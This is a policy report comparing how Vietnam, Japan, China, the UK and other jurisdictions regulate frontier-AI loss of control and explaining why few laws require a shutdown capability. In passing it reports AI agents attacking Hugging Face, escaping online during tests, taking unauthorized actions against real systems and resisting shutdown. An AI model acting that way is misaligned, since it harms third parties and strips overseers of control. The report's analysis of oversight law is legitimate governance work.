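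President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before a wider release. A White House official said the framework for these reviews was finished by its deadline of 1 August, but the administration hadn't published it by 6 August. Because the tests are voluntary, a company that disliked a result could release the model anyway, unless the government used export controls again.

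The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If that fails, he could reintroduce it and use the opportunity to rewrite the testing exclusion. He would then be part of the new Democratic majority's leadership, since he was elected caucus chair on 18 November.

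## What do other countries' laws say about loss of control?

No law in force outside the EU, the United States and South Korea seems to name loss of control of a frontier model and require its developer to prevent it. Vietnam's AI law comes closest, because it makes developers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. China covers loss of control more directly, but in a document that doesn't bind companies. Japan's government is planning binding rules.

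National texts fall into five grades according to how they treat loss of control: silent, mentioned as a principle, non-binding guidance, binding duty to assess, and binding duty to be able to halt. A text can rank above silent without using the words "loss of control" if it would cover a model that had escaped its developer's control. South Korea's Article 32 falls under binding duty to assess, because it requires the developers of the largest models to manage risks but not to build a stop function.

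### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation published by the government's news portal, refers to human control repeatedly. Article 4 makes it a principle that people can oversee and intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems. Article 7 prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the oversight mechanisms that the law requires.

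That ban would cover a company that switched off its monitoring to save money. It fits less well when an agent suppresses its own monitoring alerts, because the law applies to organizations and individuals, and an agent is neither. A prosecutor would have to show that the company itself had disabled the monitoring.

The strongest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene, and the deployer must keep intervention possible while the system is in use. A government decree adds that deployers must watch for deviations and act promptly to reduce any serious risk within their control, as Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* Neither the law nor the decree expressly requires a stop button, but a power to intervene is unlikely to satisfy them if it can't stop a dangerous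 system.

The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 AI systems on Vietnam's official high-risk list, which took effect on 15 August 2026. They fall into six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The authorities can suspend a system before its deadline if it could cause serious harm.

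Article 12 is more useful against loss of control because it applies to AI systems of every risk level. After a serious incident, the system's developer and provider must quickly repair, suspend or recall it. They must also notify the authorities, who can order a suspension or recall. An incident counts as serious if it causes significant harm, or a risk of significant harm, to any of several interests, including property and cybersecurity, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would easily fit this definition, although California's emergency services office found it not reportable.

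The company must send a first report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise, followed by a fuller one within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). These reports are supposed to go through a national online portal, but it hadn't launched when the firm wrote in June, and the government had announced no formal alternative.

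Article 12 lets a developer repair the system and keep it running instead of halting it. A developer that couldn't repair, suspend or recall its model would be in breach, so the article implies that developers need a shutdown capability. However, it doesn't require anyone to test that capability beforehand, and the breach would come to light only once the model was out of control.

The law also covers only AI activities in Vietnam. OpenAI's tests in July took place elsewhere, so the law would probably not have applied to them even if the agents had attacked a Vietnamese company.

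### What Vietnam removed from its draft

An earlier draft of 10 October 2025, the Vietnamese National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), would have gone further on several of these points. It also covered activities abroad that affected users or organizations in Vietnam, and its section on general-purpose models drew heavily on EU concepts, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*.

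Under that section, every provider of a general-purpose model would have had to ensure human control over how the model operated. Models with systemic risk would have faced stricter rules. A model could have entered this group because of its capabilities, because its size or computing power exceeded a government threshold, or because a national AI committee designated it. Its provider would have had to test it by trying to make it misbehave, manage its risks continuously and report serious incidents. The authorities could have suspended the model while they reassessed it, or banned it from the Vietnamese market if the provider broke the rules or the model caused serious consequences.

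The October draft also had a better test for when a system must be stopped. Developers and providers would have had to act on any technical fault, distorted result or "hành vi ngoài dự kiến" (unexpected behaviour), and to fix, suspend or recall a system that might cause harm. The final law requires a risk of *significant* harm. The OpenAI agent that got online in September 2026 was clearly behaving unexpectedly, but it is debatable whether it created that level of risk.

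The final law improved on the draft by narrowing a restriction on intervention. The draft required deployers and users to report such problems to the provider and barred them from intervening in the system without permission, so a business might have hesitated to stop its agent from deleting files. The final law bars users of high-risk systems from making unauthorized changes to the system's features.

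By late November a new draft had cut the obligations for general-purpose models, as Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The enacted law mentions these models only as technology that the state should build and support. The decree confirms the change of approach, since its risk categories apply to a model only when it is a component of a particular system, according to Nam Dương in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*. A developer therefore has no duties under the high-risk rules merely for having trained a frontier model, even if the model becomes part of a high-risk hospital system.

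The final law also weakened the rights of people affected by a decision. The October draft gave them a right to a reasonable explanation of a high-risk system's decision about them, including the data it used and the grounds for the result. Under the final law, providers and deployers need only give them public information about how the system works in general, so a bank would not have to tell a borrower why its software rejected their loan application.

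### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025 doesn't mention loss of control. In the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), businesses' main duty is to cooperate with government measures. The government must write guidelines, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The Act contains no penalties and doesn't require anyone to oversee or stop an AI system.

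The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) followed on 19 December 2025. It recommends that a human make the final decision on how far and under what conditions to use AI, and that developers and businesses use the latest technology to prevent "unintended operations or malfunctions". Compliance is voluntary. The guideline mentions shutdowns only as something to avoid, such as when an attacker forces a system offline, and it recommends that operators plan to keep their services running. This is sensible advice for most businesses, but it has little to do with stopping a model when necessary.

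Japan's guidance addresses loss of control only indirectly. Its voluntary guideline refers businesses to a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led. That code asks developers of advanced AI to consider the risk that models will copy themselves or train other models.

This approach may soon change. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft plan to impose safety duties on businesses whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability. The state would enforce these duties through reports, recommendations and orders backed by penalties, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). On 27 November, a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The bill would require developers and operators of high-performance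 AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents. A Sina report of 29 November, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, lists loss of control among the threats that prompted the bill.

Japan's plan would set a maximum fine of 100 million yen, or about $628,000, for disobeying an order, and individuals could face up to a year in prison (Faisal, 2026, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*). The fine is roughly 30 times South Korea's maximum but still small for a frontier developer, so the threat of prison may matter more. The plan also covers foreign companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

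The orders may come too slowly to stop a model that is already out of control. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), also based on Kyodo, describes them as a measure against companies that refuse to consult the government after a problem has occurred. An agent can do a lot of damage while officials wait for a company to respond. The duty to take safety measures could work earlier. If the final rules counted a working stop function among those measures, companies would in effect have to be able to halt their models. Japan has only guidance until the bill passes.

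### Taiwan and Kazakhstan

Taiwan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, took effect on 14 January 2026. It sets out seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI, including human autonomy and safety. The principle of human autonomy suggests that people should remain in charge of AI. But Li and Hsiung note in *AI Watch* that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector, so a private developer that lost control of a model wouldn't have broken the Act.

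The Act leaves the details to later rules. According to Morrison Foerster, the digital ministry has already issued a first version of a risk classification framework under Article 16. The ministry also plans to help sector regulators write risk-based rules. Those regulators could eventually require a stop function for medical AI, for example, but a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector might still have no regulator.

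Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 2026, binds businesses. It sorts AI systems by risk and places a general duty on their owners and operators to assess and manage that risk. The law was written mainly for products and services and doesn't appear to have separate rules for frontier models.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by the national committee for cybersecurity standards, deals with loss of control more openly than any other national text discussed here. It makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and discusses the possibility of AI acting outside human control. It recommends keeping people in charge of important decisions and providing measures such as circuit breakers so that they can intervene in extreme situations.

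This is close in substance to a duty to be able to halt a system, but the framework is guidance, so ignoring it would not by itself break the law. It could still have practical force, because Chinese regulators often turn such documents into technical standards, and companies that need official approval for their services have good reason to follow them.

China's binding rules mostly address dangers other than loss of control. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop producing illegal content when they discover it and to correct the model. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but they give developers no specific duty to retain control of their models. A December 2025 consultation draft on humanlike chatbots would have required a person to take over a conversation if a user threatened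 suicide. This is human intervention in a running system, but it is meant to protect the user rather than to regain control of the model.

No binding Chinese rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to require a developer to be able to halt a frontier model or an agent. Chinese agencies often issue new measures and drafts, so this finding could quickly go out of date.

### The UK, Canada and Brazil

The UK has no statute on frontier models. Its government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful ones, but does not seem to have introduced a bill. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, and nothing comparable appears to have replaced it. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require human oversight of high-risk systems and set requirements for some general-purpose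 models, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it.

### International texts

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that can bind the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. States that ratify it must have measures to assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. A state could meet these duties without requiring AI systems to have a stop function, and it has a good deal of freedom in how it applies the convention to private companies. The convention also requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, which would help someone refused a loan more than the victims of a model that escaped its operator's control.

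At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This resembles the rule in the EU's Code of Practice and has the same weakness, because each company sets its own threshold. The commitments also have no regulator to enforce them.

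In a separate statement in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognized that a model could pose a severe risk if it can evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. Governments with no law on loss of control have thus acknowledged the danger, but the statement creates no legal duty.

The US and Chinese statements of autumn 2026 are weaker still. According to China's account of the November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither remark binds a developer, and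 involving humans in military decisions does not ensure that anyone can stop a commercial model.

Axios reported in September that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. This may prove more useful in practice, because officials in Washington would know whom to contact if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese servers.

### The grades

| Country or text | Status | Grade | What the grade rests on |
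|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, AI systems | In force | Binding duty to be able to halt, by implication | Human intervention in high-risk systems; repair, suspension or recall of any system after a serious incident |
| Vietnam, general-purpose models as such | In force | Silent | The law only promotes them |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | In force | Silent | Cooperation with government measures |
| Japan, 2025 guideline | Voluntary | Non-binding guidance | Prevention of unintended operation |
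| Taiwan | In force | Mentioned as a principle | Human autonomy, addressed to the government |
| Kazakhstan | In force | Binding duty to assess | General risk management |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Non-binding guidance | Prevention of loss of control; emergency intervention |
| China, binding rules | In force | Silent, as far as is known | Duties mostly about content and security |
| UK and Canada | No frontier law | Silent | |
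| Brazil | Bill | Silent until enacted | |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Binding duty to assess | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Non-binding guidance | Companies' promise not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks |
| US and Chinese statements | Political | Mentioned as a principle | Human control in general |

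Vietnam's law would probably be less effective in an emergency at a frontier developer than its grade suggests, because its rules were written for products in use in Vietnam, where no leading frontier model is trained. China's Framework 2.0 gets a lower grade because it isn't binding, although China has several developers of highly capable models.

The survey covered statutes, implementing rules, official guidance and bills, and the evidence for its grades is uneven. The grades for Vietnam and Japan are based on published translations of their laws, while Taiwan's is based on the digital ministry's summary and law firms' accounts. The entries for Kazakhstan, China, the UK, Canada, Brazil and the Council of Europe convention are less certain, and any changes later in 2026 are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether any of the 46 items on Vietnam's high-risk list would cover a general-purpose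 assistant or agent.

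## Why do so few laws outside the EU deal with loss of control?

Legislators rarely record why they left something out of a law, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The direct evidence comes from a few ministers' statements, California's legislative papers, and drafts that had provisions removed before they became law. Seven explanations seem plausible, and more than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

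| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Legislators copied laws about decisions and products | Gaps in the original reappear in the copy |
| No frontier developer is within reach | Places with developers legislate and others don't |
| Governments compete for investment, and companies lobby | Duties shrink between the draft and the final law |
| Legislators doubt the risk or the evidence for it | Laws ask for information first and get stricter as evidence grows |
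| Legislators wrote the laws before capable agents existed | Older laws are silent and newer ones aren't |
| Governments rely on safety institutes, company promises and existing powers | Governments with these substitutes legislate least |
| Nobody agrees on a test of "control" | Laws avoid the term, or each defines it differently |

Political scientists who study how laws spread would recognize some of these mechanisms. Governments imitate laws they respect, and they compete for business. They also learn from each other's results, but no country has yet enforced a duty to halt a frontier model, so governments have little evidence about how such a duty works.

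### Laws copied from other fields

A legislature with few AI specialists often bases its AI law on a text written elsewhere. Data protection law focuses on decisions and product safety law on intended uses, so a statute based on either can easily fail to cover a model that does harm before anyone has put it to use.

Thailand's draft decree on AI didn't regulate general-purpose AI because it followed an early version of the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2024).

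*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance and bills in 19 countries and the EU, none of which it counts as home to a frontier developer. It finds 90 prohibitions on ways of using AI and only 24 on what an AI system can do. Nearly four in five of the institutions involved predate their work on AI. Outside the EU, most duties to assess risk concern fundamental rights and general harm to society, in language the paper describes as inherited from data protection.

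The AI Act may spread less than the GDPR did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so other countries don't get the benefit of EU rules automatically. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because some safety measures change the model itself.

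A state that copies another's law can copy its coverage of loss of control as well as its gaps. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, New York Governor Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's SB 53. New York's law therefore refers to loss of control, as California's does, and likewise imposes no duty to halt.

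Imitation explains Vietnam's law poorly. It could account for a provision that legislators never thought of, but Vietnam's October 2025 draft had a section on general-purpose models that drew on the EU's, and the final law dropped it.

### No developer to regulate

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all other countries. A dependent state can't send an inspector to a frontier developer's head office, and may see little point in telling that developer how to run its tests.

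Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI. He thought that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The EU does not fit this explanation well. Schwab and colleagues place even France's Mistral below the 10^26 threshold, yet the EU has the most detailed rules on loss of control. All five provisions they found that make loss of control part of assessing a model's risks during development are in EU texts. Market size may explain such rules better than where developers are based.

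Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would make AI providers evaluate their systems, assess serious risks and report incidents, but none has passed. The Australian state of New South Wales addresses loss of control through rules for its own purchasing and use of AI. State agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether a system can be shut down without resisting.

### Investment, access and lobbying

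A government may decide that a strict law would do it more harm than good. Governments usually fear that companies will invest elsewhere, but for a state that depends on foreign AI, losing access to it is the more serious worry. Reynolds worried that Britain might pass a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin also relays a Guardian report that officials feared the UK's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

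In South Korea, the motive appears in official papers. According to Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the science ministry described the effect of its grace period on fines as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI *Strategy* Committee, which Min reads as a shift from oversight to growth. In Canada, an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues expected no general AI statute and said the government prefers sector-specific rules because it prioritizes commercialization.

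Lobbying may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 as it stood in early July 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee was only then proposing to add a duty to disclose a shutdown capability, so these groups weren't responding to that duty. The final law left it out. City & State attributes significant changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers, and quotes Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of New York's act, accusing technology and venture capital interests of trying to write their own safety laws.

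It is reasonable to infer that industry pressure weakened SB 53, but the reason for any one deletion, including that of the shutdown provision, is less certain. Companies' public positions show what they wanted from the bill but not which arguments persuaded legislators, and there seem to be no lobbying disclosures that settle the point.

Schwab and colleagues noticed that countries with smaller AI industries were drafting some of the most demanding bills, while those with larger ones tended to prefer voluntary measures. Governments protecting the industries they already have would explain this pattern, but the researchers treat that as an open question. Those bills have not passed so far, which suggests that having little industry to protect isn't enough to get a law passed.

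California only partly fits this explanation. It has more AI investment to lose than almost anywhere else, but it still passed a law, which OpenAI later asked it to strengthen. Companies sometimes want regulation, especially if it also binds their competitors.

### Doubt about the evidence

California is also the best-documented example of how doubt about a risk can shape a law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

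The group relied on an international scientific report that sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. There was clear evidence of harm from scams, bias and privacy violations. Loss of control was among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought serious harm could come within months.

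The group concluded that policy should produce better evidence. It recommended transparency, outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. None of its eight principles calls for a shutdown capability. SB 53 set out to implement these recommendations, so its emphasis on disclosure can be traced to uncertainty about the risk.

But the report doesn't support the stronger claim that legislators should wait for proof. It points out that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It also found that evidence on loss of control had grown between its March 2025 draft and its final version in June.

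Uuk, Koivula and colleagues later checked the quality of that evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. None of the studies did well on the last of these criteria. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible".

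"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. A legislator who read the assessment could reasonably conclude that the science was immature, though the authors say this is no reason for inaction.

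Doubt about the risk explains the form of California's law quite well, but it doesn't explain why some governments accept the risk and still don't legislate. Many of these governments acknowledged the danger in the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024. The EU had much the same evidence as everyone else, but it wrote loss of control into its Code of Practice.

### Laws written before capable agents

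A legislator in 2022 would have needed unusual foresight to write a rule for hundreds of AI agents attacking another company. Schwab and colleagues note that many of the texts in their survey date from 2023 to 2026, when models were considerably less capable than today's, but they leave open whether this explains the gaps.

Timing helps explain the gap in older data protection laws and Thailand's draft, but it explains less about the newer statutes. Vietnam removed rules on general-purpose models just before passing its law in December 2025, when companies were already selling agents. In California, SB 1047 was stricter about shutdown than SB 53 was a year later, which is the opposite of what timing would predict.

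### Institutes, promises and existing powers

A government that can test models, call a company's chief executive or cut off exports may see less need for a new law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that the United States has responded to general-purpose models through evaluation and government purchasing rather than one general law. The US government also used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

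The UK relies most openly on an institute. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". Narayan compared the present with the period of early laws against child labour, which achieved little until Britain appointed factory inspectors in 1833.

The comparison with factory inspectors supports the case for expertise, but the inspectors enforced a statute, and the AI Security Institute has none to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on the results. A British official who discovered that a model resisted shutdown could tell the company and the minister, but couldn't order the company to do anything.

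Reliance on substitutes can't explain why Peru and South Africa have no law on controlling general-purpose AI, because they have no provisions on evaluating it either. Having an institute also doesn't always prevent legislation, since South Korea has both an institute and a statute.

### No agreed test of control

Loss of control is harder to regulate than speeding because it is harder to measure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, on a scale with three levels. In a *deviation*, the system causes harm that people can easily contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is permanent. Legislators have to decide where on this scale a duty begins, and setting that point too low or too high is harmful.

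The existing texts show little agreement. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to prohibiting loss of control:

- Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says AI shouldn't autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for a kill switch that works in real time.
- India's guidelines want a human to approve critical actions.
- The EU's Code tells companies not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

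No two of these use the same threshold. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only four mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three of those are in New South Wales and one is in India.

In March 2024, India told companies to get government approval for "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI, then withdrew the requirement within weeks. Freshfields notes that the government never explained what those words meant. This vagueness may not be why the government withdrew the rule, but it would have made the rule very hard to apply.

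Even so, legislators often regulate things they can't measure precisely, such as negligence. A company can also test one part of control fairly easily by timing how long its staff take to stop a running model. Legislators have good reason to be careful about specifying when a company must halt a model, since no general test of control exists, but that doesn't justify failing to ask whether the company is able to halt it.

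### China, South Korea and California compared

China and California can both regulate frontier developers, but neither requires them to be able to halt a model. The power to regulate these developers therefore isn't enough to produce such a duty. China's government planned to submit a draft AI law in 2024, according to Freshfields, but by August 2026 the country still had no general AI statute.

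Chinese officials may not feel they need to impose a duty to halt AI systems, because a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must already register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. These requirements give them power over the company that officials in California lack. This is an inference, since there seems to be no official Chinese explanation for the missing duty. The assessment wouldn't necessarily cover an agent that escaped during an internal test, which is where loss of control is most likely to start.

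South Korea and California both set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but their AI industries are very different. California's threshold covers companies based in the state. Min expected very few models to meet South Korea's, and no Korean model had met it when Park studied the act. A duty that falls almost entirely on foreign companies is easier to enact because it places little burden on local industry. But South Korea didn't add a duty to halt, even though it would have fallen mainly on American companies. Schwab and colleagues found that the South Korean act names no catastrophic risk, and this omission looks more like the influence of older regulation than a concession to local developers.

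The comparisons suggest that different explanations fit different countries. Copying and early drafting best explain laws that were probably written without considering frontier models. Fear of losing investment or access seems the best explanation where legislators considered a duty and then removed or rejected it, as in Vietnam and the UK. Doubt about the evidence mattered most in California, though lobbying probably also played a part. The lack of a test better explains why some laws address loss of control vaguely than why others omit it.

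### What the summer of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face made it much harder to call loss of control hypothetical, and it wasn't an isolated case. Schwab and colleagues report that in July the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 occasions, over ten test runs, on which agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

Several governments started moving after that summer, as one would expect if doubt had been the main obstacle. Japan, which had relied on guidance, began planning binding duties with penalties. California's governor ordered work on a kill switch, and members of Congress proposed one. These are still mostly plans and bills, but five months is a short time to pass a law.

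The UK sought more power over AI companies while resisting new legal duties for them. In September, Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This suggests that the government didn't consider foreign developers beyond the reach of British law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December, Reynolds was rejecting a frontier AI law and saying that independent testing before release shouldn't become a legal duty.

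British ministers' objections were about access, competition between the United States and China, and what one country can do alone. They didn't dismiss the danger, and Narayan spoke of taking the industry's warnings "extremely seriously". At least in the UK, then, better evidence of the risk hasn't removed the main obstacle to legislation.

### The case for leaving the gap

Not legislating can be a considered choice. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away. If a British law led American companies to stop giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models, the institute would know less about the dangers. A country could therefore lose its best source of information by imposing a duty that nobody obeyed.

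Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that countries without frontier developers can achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to constrain its development. They suggest that countries may have chosen to regulate uses, rather than tried and failed to regulate models. Rules on use can have real force even when they aren't formally binding. A bank in the United Arab Emirates, for example, risks losing its licence if it ignores its regulator's guidance on AI.

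The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), gives the fullest reply. It praises the AI Security Institute but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will provide access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when officials think a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. It accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, and wants an international convention as well as domestic law. Its chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin.

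Rules on uses of AI also tend to apply to the same events as the laws they came from. A bank may have to report a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment. If its AI agent ignored an order to stop but caused none of these, the bank might not have to report it.

A legislature that waits for conclusive evidence of the most dangerous abilities would probably get it only from an accident. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of these abilities responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model onto the open internet to see whether it can copy itself and survive.

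The defence of inaction is strongest for a small country considering a full system of rules for foreign developers, because such a country risks losing access and may be unable to enforce the rules. It is much weaker for the United States and China, where the developers are. It is also a weak reason to reject smaller measures. A government that buys AI for its hospitals could ask suppliers to show that staff can shut the system down, as New South Wales does for its agencies, without passing a frontier AI law. This would protect hospitals from the systems they buy, though it wouldn't stop a model that escaped during a test in California.
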